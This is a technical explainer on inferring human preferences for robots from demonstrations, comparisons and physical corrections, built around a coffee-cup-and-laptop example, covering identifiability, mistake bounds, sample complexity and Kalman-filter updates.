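| Over the laptop, 10% chance of a spill | −2 | −2 |
| Over the laptop, 50% chance of a spill | −10 | +2 |
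| Round the laptop | −1 | −1 |

The person demonstrates with a half-full cup, which spills 10% of the time, and both rewards favour the detour. With a cup filled to the brim, which spills half the time, the robot still takes the detour under the first reward. Under the second, it goes straight over the keyboard, because that reward gives it credit for spills.

The problem is general, even though the second reward is contrived. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change in a new environment, then for any average value you choose, some reward fits the old demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that value there. For example, a reward of −27.5 for no spill and +227.5 for a spill would give moving the brimming cup over the laptop an average of +100. Even a tiny change in probabilities is enough, like one that might occur between a simulator and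 a real arm. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of a step, and it does not cover comparisons in which the person sees the spill.

Potential shaping is safer because it preserves the best behaviour in every environment, provided the discount factor stays the same. If γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the original reward gives 3 for the run over the laptop and 4 for the detour. The shaped reward gives 5 and 4, so the robot switches to the run over the laptop.

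### Watching people under different conditions

If a change of conditions can expose a wrong reward, the robot can look for such changes while it is still learning. Cao and colleagues worked out how much this helps. They assume that the robot has watched long enough to know exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation, and that the person's choices follow a version of the Boltzmann formula. Every reward that explains the behaviour then has the form

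f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′) + v(s)

Here π(a|s) is how often the person takes action a in situation s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ follows, and λ measures how random the person's choices are. The value v(s) is how well the person can expect to do from situation s onward. The robot can choose any v, and for each one exactly one reward fits π.

With 100 situations and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The robot observes four probabilities in each situation, but only three are independent because they add up to 1. That gives 300 independent numbers and leaves 100 of the reward's numbers undetermined, however many demonstrations the robot watches. They remain undetermined because a person may take an action because they like it or because they like where it leads, and their behaviour mixes the two.

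To separate them, the robot needs to watch people with the same reward act under two different discount factors or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics (the probabilities T). In the example with 100 situations, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. Under a condition that Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour in their setting because the task never ends. The cup example shows why changing the discount factor helps. At γ = 0.5, the shaped reward predicts that most people will carry the coffee over the laptop, while the original reward predicts that most will go round.

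The condition rules out pairs of environments that are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, in terms of shaping, that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same shaped reward. Two identical kitchens fail the condition. Two nearly identical kitchens might meet it in theory, but Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated behaviour can then become large errors in the reward.

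One environment can be enough if the task has a deadline. The reward must also not change over time, the robot must know the reward for the final situation, and the person's actions must lead to paths that are varied enough. Near the deadline, the person has little future to consider, so their choices depend mostly on immediate rewards. The robot can use those rewards to interpret the earlier choices.

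These mathematical results apply to perfectly known behaviour, and nobody can set a person's discount factor. It is easier to change the dynamics, for instance by having the person demonstrate with a full cup as well as a half-full one. That would distinguish between the two spill rewards above. The theorem doesn't cover those rewards, though, because Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action.

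### Choosing when the ambiguity remains

Sometimes the robot has to act before anyone can give it more varied signals. Most existing methods pick one of the rewards that fit and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set and choosing whatever does least badly if the worst reward in the set turns out to be true:

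choose x to minimise the largest loss L(r, x) over all rewards r that fit

The loss depends on what the robot has to do. If it has to choose a route, the loss is how far that route falls short of the best one under r. In the brimming cup example, suppose the robot considers only the two spill rewards and must commit to one route. It takes the detour, because that could fall short by at most 3, if the person likes spills, while the straight route could fall short by 9, if the person hates them. Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 3, the uninformativeness of the signals for that use. If it is too large, the robot should ask for more signals or accept a weaker guarantee.

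Ambiguity tolerance is a yes-or-no test that can be hard to check in practice. The worst-case loss is a number, so a robot can go ahead when the remaining rewards disagree only slightly.

Lazzati and Metelli also wrote an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest preference consistent with the signals and reports the midpoint. In their example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. The algorithm received six signals from her: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. It had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left.

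The true answer was 0.39. The signals were consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned 0.20 with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from those consistent with the signals could have led to an error twice as large. But because the range includes both negative and positive values, Rob-ReL could not guarantee which policy Alice preferred, even after six signals about a reward with three unknown numbers.

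The worst case also ignores how plausible each reward is. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the candidate rewards. A robot with a sensible initial belief would assign almost no probability to a person enjoying spilled coffee, but that belief comes from the designer, as does the short list of features.

### Mistakes or preferences

So far the robot has known how the person turns a reward into behaviour, even if only through a simple model such as "Boltzmann-rational with β = 1". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the robot has to infer this too. They describe a person by two parts, a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the actions and has to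 infer both parts from them.

Without any assumptions about the planner, every reward fits every behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that would produce the observed actions regardless. A person who guides the cup round the laptop might dislike coffee above the keyboard and plan well, love it there and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and move out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the robot then does, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

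Watching the person in more environments helped with the earlier kinds of ambiguity but may not help with this one, because the planner that always plans badly can explain the person's behaviour in those environments too.

A robot can't identify a person's reward function just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any such program can also generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The planner that ignores its reward comes very close to that limit because it contains little besides the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the robot can't use length to tell a person's real preferences from their opposite.

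They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. The formal results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

In their example, Alice holds a full house in a poker game and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. He can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could show which reward she has, but only to an observer who already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

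People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would suffice to infer the reward function.

In the Boltzmann formula, β = 1 with weights (−5, −2) gives exactly the same probabilities as β = −1 with weights (5, 2), because the two minus signs cancel. Every robot described so far rules out the second explanation by making the modest assumption that β is positive, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

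Another reply is to learn the biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Shah and colleagues (2019) with pioneering this approach and report that they concluded it has significant practical difficulties. Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in two separate steps, whereas the impossibility results concern learning both at once from the same behaviour. The approach also needs assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann mention two. Either the person's planner is close to noisily rational, or the robot can first study the planner in tasks where it already knows the reward. Studying the planner this way works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in those tasks as in the new one.

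Other researchers have assumed a specific bias, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred its strength along with the person's preferences. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, and a wrong model can itself do harm.

With a robot arm, a person who struggles with the equipment is a more realistic worry than one who plans backwards. Suppose someone guides a heavy arm low over the corner of the laptop. They may like that path, or they may have been unable to lift the arm any higher. If they struggle every time, further demonstrations will look the same. The robot could show them the low path and a higher one and ask which is better. If they choose the higher one, their choice conflicts with their demonstration. The robot can trust the comparison over the demonstration only if it assumes that people judge motions more reliably than they perform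 them.

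## How many signals it takes

Counting gives a minimum number of signals for the questions that signals can settle. If a reward has ten features and each weight has one of ten possible levels, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sets of weights, and telling them apart takes log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33.2 bits. Each comparison or stop provides at most 1 bit, so the robot needs at least 34 of them, even if the person never makes a mistake and every answer halves the remaining candidates.

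Real signals carry less information than that. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum number of answers rises to about 63. If 20% of answers are wrong, it rises to about 120. In the earlier example with two features, seeing whether the person pushed the arm gave the robot 0.17 bits on average. At that rate, learning ten weights would take about 195 observations. A demonstration that selects one of a billion paths can carry up to 30 bits, so counting bits alone does not rule out learning all ten weights from two demonstrations.

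Knowing the minimum number of signals does not give us a method for reaching it, and the questions that would halve the remaining candidates every time, starting from ten billion, may never come up in a real kitchen. To work out how many signals are enough, we also have to specify where the tasks come from, when the person steps in and what the robot does with each signal.

### A lasting preference and a changing task

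*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a robot that does a series of tasks for the same person. The person judges the robot by the sum of two rewards, θ* + R. The robot doesn't know θ*, which stays the same in every task. In the cup task, θ* would include the person's dislike of coffee above the keyboard. R belongs to the current task and is known to the robot. It might reward getting the cup to the table quickly.

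In the paper's example, R rewards a self-driving car for completing a parallel park, and θ* covers courtesy to other road users. A car that optimised only R might park successfully but box in the cars next to it.

In each task the robot proposes a plan. If the plan falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour. Otherwise the person does nothing. They only have to judge whether the shortfall is larger than ε, not how large it is. Amin and colleagues argue that a flaw the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake.

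A single task cannot identify θ*, because infinitely many rewards lead to the same best behaviour in it. But for almost any two rewards, θ and θ′, some task can distinguish them. The proof adds a task reward R = −θ′, so that someone with the reward θ′ gets a total of zero in every situation and all behaviours are equally good for them. Someone with the reward θ still prefers some situations to others, so in an environment where they can move from a worse situation to a better one, some behaviours are better for them than others.

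The only exception is a pair of rewards that differ by the same constant in every situation, which makes no difference to behaviour in any task. Amin and colleagues remove this ambiguity by setting the reward of one reference situation to zero.

The changing task reward also lets the robot learn the scale of θ*, which it could not learn from the optimal demonstrations in the previous section. The task reward R is in known units, and a person who cares twice as much about avoiding the laptop will give up twice as much of it to do so.

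### When the robot may choose the tasks

If the robot can set any task, it can learn every situation's reward to within an error of ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. The number of demonstrations grows in proportion to log(1/ε), so each extra one halves the error.

The proof uses an artificial environment. In every situation except the reference one, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference situation, where the reward is zero forever. They stay if θ* + R is positive in their current situation and leave if it is negative. From this choice, the robot learns whether θ* is above or below −R in that situation, and it can then run a binary search by adjusting R.

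Suppose the person's lasting reward for having the cup above the laptop is −0.6, and the robot knows only that this reward is between −1 and 1.

| Task reward above the laptop | Total reward | What the person does | Remaining range for the lasting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | Leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | Stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.025 | Stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |

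After four demonstrations the robot guesses the middle of the range, −0.5625, which is off by at most 0.0625. After seven, the error would be below 0.01.

The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of situations, because each demonstration contains a "stay" or "leave" for every situation. With ten unknown rewards, four demonstrations are enough to learn each reward to within 0.1. That is as precise as placing each reward at one of ten levels between −1 and 1, which takes 33.2 bits for all ten, and four demonstrations contain forty "stay" or "leave" answers.

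No one gives demonstrations like these on a real robot arm. The person has to show what they would do from every starting point and choose correctly even when the options differ by only 0.025. The robot has to design the whole environment around its question and set a separate incentive for each situation. Someone who guides an arm from the cabinet to the table shows one run from one starting point, which might answer only one of the ten questions. Amin and colleagues mention that a slightly longer proof works without task rewards, but the robot still needs the same freedom to redesign the environment.

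The paper also covers a robot that can set the task reward but has to work in a fixed environment. The robot can identify the reward there only if its available behaviours differ in every direction, meaning in every weighted combination of features. The guaranteed accuracy worsens in proportion as variation shrinks in the direction where the behaviours differ least.

### When the tasks simply arrive

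A household robot has to do whatever tasks come up. Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes the robot can make when an adversary picks the tasks, so their guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks.

Their algorithm tracks which weights are still possible. Lazzati and Metelli call the rewards that fit all the signals the feasible set. After many cuts this set can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in any number of dimensions. The robot plans as if the centre, c, were the true θ*. When the person demonstrates something better, the robot cuts the ellipsoid in half through the centre, discards the wrong half and encloses the other in the smallest ellipsoid that fits.

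In one step of the cup task, with weights between −1 and 1, the robot starts with c = (0, 0), so it assumes that the person has no lasting preferences. The task reward is (0, −0.1), a small penalty for extra length, so the robot plans the straight route. The person's lasting weights are actually (−0.5, −0.2). When these are added to the task reward, the straight route scores −0.2 and the detour −0.09. The difference of 0.11 barely exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the plan counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the detour.

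The robot can work out which half to keep from two facts. The demonstrated route beats the plan by more than ε under the person's total reward. It does not beat the plan under the robot's own weights, because the robot chose the plan that was best for c:

(θ* + R)·(Φ(shown) − Φ(planned)) > ε

(c + R)·(Φ(shown) − Φ(planned)) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task reward:

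(θ* − c)·(Φ(shown) − Φ(planned)) > ε

So θ* must lie in the half where this product is positive. In the example, the two routes differ by (−0.4, 0.3), and the cut falls along the same line as the robot's first comparison in the earlier section. Later cuts don't have to pass through the origin, because the centre will have moved.

Cutting an ellipsoid in half does not halve the robot's uncertainty, because the new ellipsoid has to bulge out beyond the cut. In two dimensions, the smallest ellipse around half a disc still has 77% of the disc's area. In d dimensions, a standard result from linear programming guarantees only that

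new volume ≤ e^(−1/(2(d+1))) × old volume

With 4 weights the factor is e^(−1/10), or 0.905, so the volume is sure to halve after about 7 mistakes (10·ln 2 = 6.9). With 20 weights the factor is e^(−1/42), or 0.976, and halving the volume can take about 29 mistakes.

To learn each weight twice as precisely, the robot has to halve the ellipsoid's width in every direction. That shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^d, which takes d times as many mistakes as halving the volume once.

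The process has to end because the algorithm never discards weights very close to θ*. If Amin and colleagues scale the features so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, any discarded set of weights differs from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. The volume therefore cannot shrink below a certain size. Comparing that size with the starting volume gives the limit on the total number of mistakes:

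M ≤ 2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε)

In the O notation this is O(d² log(d/ε)). The table shows what the formulas give for three sizes of reward.

| Number of weights | Mistakes to halve the volume | Mistakes to halve the width in every direction | Limit on all mistakes, with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 175 |
| 10 | 15 | 152 | 1,065 |
| 20 | 29 | 582 | 4,357 |

The tolerance ε matters much less than the number of weights. With 4 weights, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 175 to 267.

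### How pessimistic the limit is

These are worst-case guarantees. A robot with 20 weights would make thousands of mistakes only if each one removed as little volume as is geometrically possible, and real kitchens aren't arranged to make that happen. The algorithm also ignores every task in which the person did nothing, although not intervening is some evidence that the plan was good.

However, Amin and colleagues proved that some mistakes are unavoidable. In their proof, an adversary tests one weight at a time. In each task, the robot can either do nothing or do something that involves only that weight's feature, and the adversary sets the task reward so that both options look equally good given everything the robot has seen. Whatever its algorithm, the robot is wrong about half the time. After the adversary has gone through all d weights, the range of possible values for each has roughly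 halved, and the adversary starts again with new task rewards. The total number of mistakes is at least proportional to d·log(1/ε).

With 20 weights and ε = 0.1, the constants in the proof give an average of at least 10 mistakes, and the upper limit is 4,357. The paper does not establish where the true requirement lies between d and d².

The guarantee also optimistically assumes that the person notices every mistake larger than ε, always demonstrates the best behaviour and never changes their mind, and that the robot has the right features. A single bad demonstration can make the robot discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains θ*, and the algorithm has no step for recovering it.

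### Learning from single runs

The limit also assumes that a demonstration reveals the average features of the person's behaviour. A real person shows one run, which may go unusually well or badly by luck. Luck also affects the robot's own run, so Amin and colleagues have the person judge each action instead of the total reward. An action counts as a mistake if it is worse than the best available action by more than ε.

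The person then demonstrates from the exact situation where the robot went wrong. If they started again at the cabinet, they might never reach that situation, and then their run would not help. It could even collect less reward than the robot's, because the person intervenes only in runs that contain a mistake.

To average out the luck, the robot collects a batch of mistakes before each cut. The batch size grows in proportion to 1/ε², so a tolerance ten times as strict needs roughly a hundred times as many mistakes per cut. The limit on the total is now roughly proportional to d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Greater precision required few extra mistakes with full policies, but with single runs it raises the limit more than any other requirement.

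### Choosing from a finite list

The ellipsoid covers infinitely many possible weights. Suppose the designer instead lists N candidate rewards, one of which is correct. In each round, the learner picks a route and the person then shows an acceptable one. Several routes may be acceptable, and the learner never finds out whether its own was among them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a learner in this setting needs to make at most log₂ N mistakes. They study programs that answer questions, but the argument also works for routes.

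An obvious method is to drop every candidate that rejects the person's route and then follow the majority of those left. With N candidates, the robot can make up to N − 1 mistakes this way, because the person's route may be acceptable under nearly all of them, so a mistake may eliminate only one.

Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving each candidate a number of votes, starting at one. After each demonstration, the learner removes the candidates that reject the person's route and doubles the votes of those that accept it but reject the learner's route. In the four-candidate example, the straight route has three votes and the detour has two, so the learner takes the straight route. The person then shows the detour.

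| Candidate | Accepts the straight route | Accepts the detour | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| B | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| D | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |

The total number of votes never goes up. The learner picks the route with the most votes, so the candidates it removes had at least as many votes as the ones whose votes it doubles. The correct candidate is never removed, and its votes double every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes, the correct candidate has 2^M votes out of a total of at most N, so M is at most log₂ N.

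For the ten billion candidates at the start of this section, that means at most 33 mistakes, compared with the ellipsoid's limit of 1,065 for ten weights. The two limits aren't quite comparable, because Joshi and colleagues' learner sees a demonstration in every round, even when it made no mistake. Their learner also has to store ten billion vote counts, while an ellipsoid in ten dimensions can be described with 65 numbers.

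### Noisy and imperfect demonstrations

All the logarithmic limits so far depend on the person never making mistakes. Recent work on *sample complexity*, the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy, shows how much that assumption helps.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses people who follow a version of the Boltzmann formula and whose reward is a weighted sum of d features. After n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights is roughly proportional to d/n, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The binary search needed four demonstrations to get the error below 0.1 and only three more to get it below 0.01.

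When the outcome of every action is certain, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, even with a very good initial guess. The result measures error by its effect on behaviour, so it does not cover differences between rewards that no data can distinguish.

Without a short list of features, the requirement grows with the number of situations. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an early minimum of order n log n for n situations. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the minimum for estimating the whole set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. It is of order

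(H³·S·A/ε²)·(log(1/δ) + S)

where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of situations, A the number of actions and δ the accepted chance of failure. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the requirement by eight. Doubling the number of situations roughly quadruples it when S is large.

The known minimum number of demonstrations needed to copy an expert is much lower. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound of order H/ε if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and of order 1/ε² if the expert's actions vary.

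Matching a demonstrator's performance also takes more demonstrations when the demonstrator is imperfect. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study a learner that has a finite list of candidate rewards and must do at most ε worse than the demonstrator on average. The number of demonstrations needed is proportional to 1/ε if the demonstrator always chooses the best option, and to 1/ε² in the worst case if the demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad. For ten billion candidates, an ε of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, that means about 520 demonstrations in the first case and 10,400 in the second, leaving out constant factors.

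Suppose there are two routes, and the person takes the better one only slightly more than half the time. The robot needs extra signals to detect that small imbalance and learn which route is better. Chakraborty and Ma show that a program doesn't need these extra signals if it may submit two answers and is judged on the better one, because it doesn't have to decide between them. A robot arm has to choose one, because it can carry the cup along only one route.

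### Why familiar tasks teach little

Suppose the robot carries the same cup past the same laptop every morning. After one demonstration it can copy the person's route and never make another mistake. It then gets no more demonstrations, so it learns nothing more about the weights.

The ellipsoid algorithm behaves similarly when tasks are only similar, not identical. The robot makes a mistake only if its weights differ from the person's in a way that affects the current task. Similar tasks depend on similar combinations of weights, and after a few cuts the robot has those combinations nearly right. Its weight on the cup's tilt may still be badly wrong, but that error stays hidden as long as tilt never affects which plan is best.

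Amin and colleagues proved that if the algorithm would make no more mistakes on any possible task, its weights are within ε of the person's. A year without mistakes in one kitchen is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the tasks that came up there.

The next mistake can therefore come very late. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) shows this for programs that have to produce new strings from an unknown set, called a language. If two candidate languages share exactly n strings, the program can produce those n without error and then make its only mistake on the next one. Similarly, a robot choosing between two rewards that agree about half-full cups could deliver a thousand of them correctly and then make a mistake on the first full one.

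Kleinberg and colleagues also extend the voting method to infinite lists of rewards. If the correct reward is in position i, the number of mistakes grows only with log i. However, they prove that an algorithm cannot always both make few mistakes and stop making them early. Any algorithm that meets an earlier guarantee on when the mistakes stop must make a number of mistakes proportional to i on some lists.

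Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested how much varied training environments help, using simulations with noisy experts, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, how the robot chose among them made little difference, and even just copying the expert was competitive. When the environments were evenly varied, a robot that got all 100 demonstrations in one environment did much worse than one that took each environment in turn. In the worst of 1,000 new environments, the single-environment robot fell short of the best behaviour by 0.18, and the other by 0.03.

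In their theory, one part of this shortfall shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part is due to partial identifiability, and only a different set of training environments can reduce it.

A robot that can choose its environments learns more from each demonstration. In a test with 100 random mazes, Villin and colleagues found that a robot that picked the most informative maze each time did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The first robot often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in those mazes, so the robot could infer that all the squares within reach were worth the same.

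## Updating the reward after a physical correction

The methods in the last section revise the robot's reward weights after a full demonstration. But when a robot arm is carrying a cup and a person pushes it away from their laptop, they expect the rest of that same run to go better. Bajcsy and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, which Losey and colleagues later described in full. It revises the weights while the person is pushing and changes the arm's path before the cup reaches the table.

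Robot arms that work near people commonly use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned path. This makes the arm safer to touch. The algorithm keeps this controller and moves the planned path.

### From a push to a new plan

The robot first plans ξ_r, the trajectory with the highest reward under its current weights θ. Whenever someone pushes the arm, the robot goes through four steps.

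1. It measures the push as a torque (a turning force) on each joint.
2. It bends ξ_r in the direction of the push to get ξ_h, the trajectory it takes the person to want.
3. It compares the features of the two trajectories and changes the weights: new θ = θ + α·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).
4. It plans again with the new weights.

The formula for the second step is

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ·A⁻¹·U

U contains the push at the current moment and zeros for every other moment. The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path, and the matrix A links neighbouring moments. Suppose the plan has seven points and the push turns one joint by 6 degrees at the fourth. In Losey and colleagues' version, the joint then turns by 4 degrees at the third and fifth points and by 2 degrees at the second and sixth, and the two ends do not move. Bajcsy and colleagues had used an A based on acceleration, which bends the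 path in a rounder curve.

In the third step, a feature that is higher on ξ_h than on ξ_r gains weight, and one that is lower loses weight. The learning rate α sets the size of the change. The push in the earlier example improved the laptop feature by 0.4 and the height feature by 0.3. If the robot starts with both weights at zero and α is 0.5, the new weights are

(0, 0) + 0.5·(0.4, 0.3) = (0.2, 0.15)

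The robot now plans a path that keeps the cup farther from the laptop and closer to the table. If the person keeps pushing, the robot repeats the four steps at the next moment, so one long push can produce several updates.

Instead of updating its weights, the robot could have adopted ξ_h as its new plan. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the robot was a point moving on a plane and its initial path was a straight line over a laptop. The simulated person guided it back whenever it strayed too far from the path they wanted. The robot that updated its weights learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections and then followed the desired path by itself. The robot that only adopted ξ_h needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed its path locally but did not change its objective.

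In the fourth step, the robot replans the whole run from the start, including the part it has already completed. If it always planned from wherever the person had pushed it, the springs would never pull back, and the person couldn't feel the robot's new plan. People use the springs' resistance to judge whether to push again.

### From the full decision problem to one line of arithmetic

An ideal robot would treat the person's weights as a hidden part of its situation and choose each movement based on both the reward it would bring and what the person's reaction would reveal about those weights. For example, it might move a little closer to the laptop to see whether the person objects. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

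Nobody can solve this problem fast enough for an arm that has to respond while a person is holding it. For an arm with seven joints, the hidden and visible quantities number fourteen (a position and a speed for each joint) plus one for each feature. Losey and colleagues cite a solver that could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four quantities. They reach the update rule through a series of approximations, each with a drawback.

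The first simplification is to have the robot act as if it will learn the true reward weights at the next moment. This version of the problem, called a QMDP, separates acting from learning, because moving to gain information is pointless if the weights are about to be known anyway. The robot still learns from any push it receives, but it never acts to provoke an informative one.

Next they replace policies with single trajectories, which the robot can compute quickly and revise when the weights change. The same move simplifies the reading of a push. To judge directly how well a torque fits some θ, the robot would have to work out how well everything could go afterwards under that θ. Instead it lets the push stand for the trajectory ξ_h and scores that:

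P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / Z(θ)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with a cost λ for the effort of moving the arm away from its plan. The denominator Z(θ) adds up the same expression over every trajectory the person could have intended, which is too much to compute. *Laplace's method* replaces that sum with the area under a bell curve centred on the robot's own trajectory. After dropping a factor that they treat as constant, Losey and colleagues are left with

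P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

Finally, the robot keeps only the most probable θ. Its initial belief is a bell curve around a starting guess θ⁰, with variance α. After several pushes, the most probable θ is the one that maximises

θ·Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ⁰‖² / (2α)

where the sum runs over the pushes. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ⁰ + α·Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)), which is the rule in the third step applied once per push. (Adding the pushes up like this assumes that they are independent given θ, an assumption that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops.)

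In the derivation, a large learning rate α means that the designer doesn't trust the starting guess, so each push changes the weights a lot. The derivation also shows a weakness in the update rule. The approximate probability rises without limit as the weights grow in the direction of the push, and only the bell curve around θ⁰ restrains them. When the robot in the earlier example kept a full belief, a second identical push changed that belief only modestly. Under the update rule, a second push with the same feature change adds another (0.2, 0.15), regardless of what the robot learned from the first. In practice, the new plan often satisfies the person before they push the same way again.

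Losey and colleagues measured part of the performance lost through the approximations. They used a simulated task with one unknown weight, either 0 or 1, for which they could solve the QMDP in full. They compared this solution with the update rule by *regret*, the reward lost relative to the best behaviour under the person's true weights. When the simulated person chose pushes as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the full QMDP solution and 0.62 for the update rule. The difference is small, but the QMDP already assumes that the robot never moves in order to learn. The comparison doesn't show how much a robot that solved the original problem would gain, or how the rule compares with the QMDP when several weights are unknown.

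### A best guess with no margin of error

After the push, the robot's weights are (0.2, 0.15), but it cannot tell from these two numbers how far to trust them. In the earlier example, the full belief assigned a probability of 0.28 to "only the laptop" and 0.25 to "only the height", so the robot could tell that it had hardly begun to distinguish the two hypotheses.

In an example from *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm carrying coffee away from a laptop. A table happens to be nearby, so the robot learns to avoid both, though the person might want the coffee to travel over the table. A robot with a single estimate of the reward avoids the table exactly as if the person had asked it to, and has no indication that it should check.

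Their remedy is a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity through noisy measurements while also tracking how uncertain the estimate is. The update looks the same, except that a matrix K replaces the fixed learning rate:

new θ = θ + K·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The filter recomputes the gain K for every correction, and K is larger for weights the robot is less sure about. Suppose the robot knows the laptop weight well, with a variance of 0.01, and is less sure of the height weight, with a variance of 1. Suppose also that each feature responds one-for-one to its own weight and that the noise in a correction has a variance of 0.25. The gain for each weight is its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the noise variance, so it is about 0.04 for the laptop and 0.8 for the height. The same push of (0.4, 0.3) now moves the laptop weight by about 0.015 and the height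 weight by 0.24. The variance of the height weight drops from 1 to 0.2, and that of the laptop weight barely changes.

Once the corrections stop, the robot can use the variances to plan cautiously. It takes its best estimate of the weights and adds versions with one weight raised or lowered by one standard deviation, which makes five candidates for two weights. It then looks for a path that does well even under the worst candidate. That search is hard for a real arm, so Losey and O'Malley use a shortcut: they find the best achievable reward under each candidate, then plan for the candidate where that reward is lowest. In their simulations, the cautious robot kept away from the table when it was unsure how the person felt about the table.

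They also simulated learning in 48 scenes with different positions for the laptop, the table and the starting point. The filter learned faster than the single-estimate rule, with smaller errors in the weights and less regret. This was a reasonably demanding test because the simulated person moved only the worst point on the path, which violates the filter's assumption about noise. But the filter also relies on a stronger assumption about people, that a correction is a noisy attempt at the best possible trajectory. The single-estimate rule requires only that the correction be an improvement.

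### Unintended learning

So far the robot has treated every effect of a push as intended. Suppose the person wanted the cup farther from the laptop and didn't care about its height. Because an arm has many joints, a push that moves the hand sideways will often lower or tilt it too. If the push lowers the cup, the robot still raises the height weight to 0.15 and carries the cup low for the rest of the run.

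Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. The person has to notice it and push again. If that second push raises the cup enough to lower the height feature by 0.3 and changes nothing else, the weights become (0.2, 0.15) + 0.5·(0, −0.3) = (0.2, 0), which is what the person originally meant. If the second push accidentally moves the cup sideways, the person has another mistake to undo.

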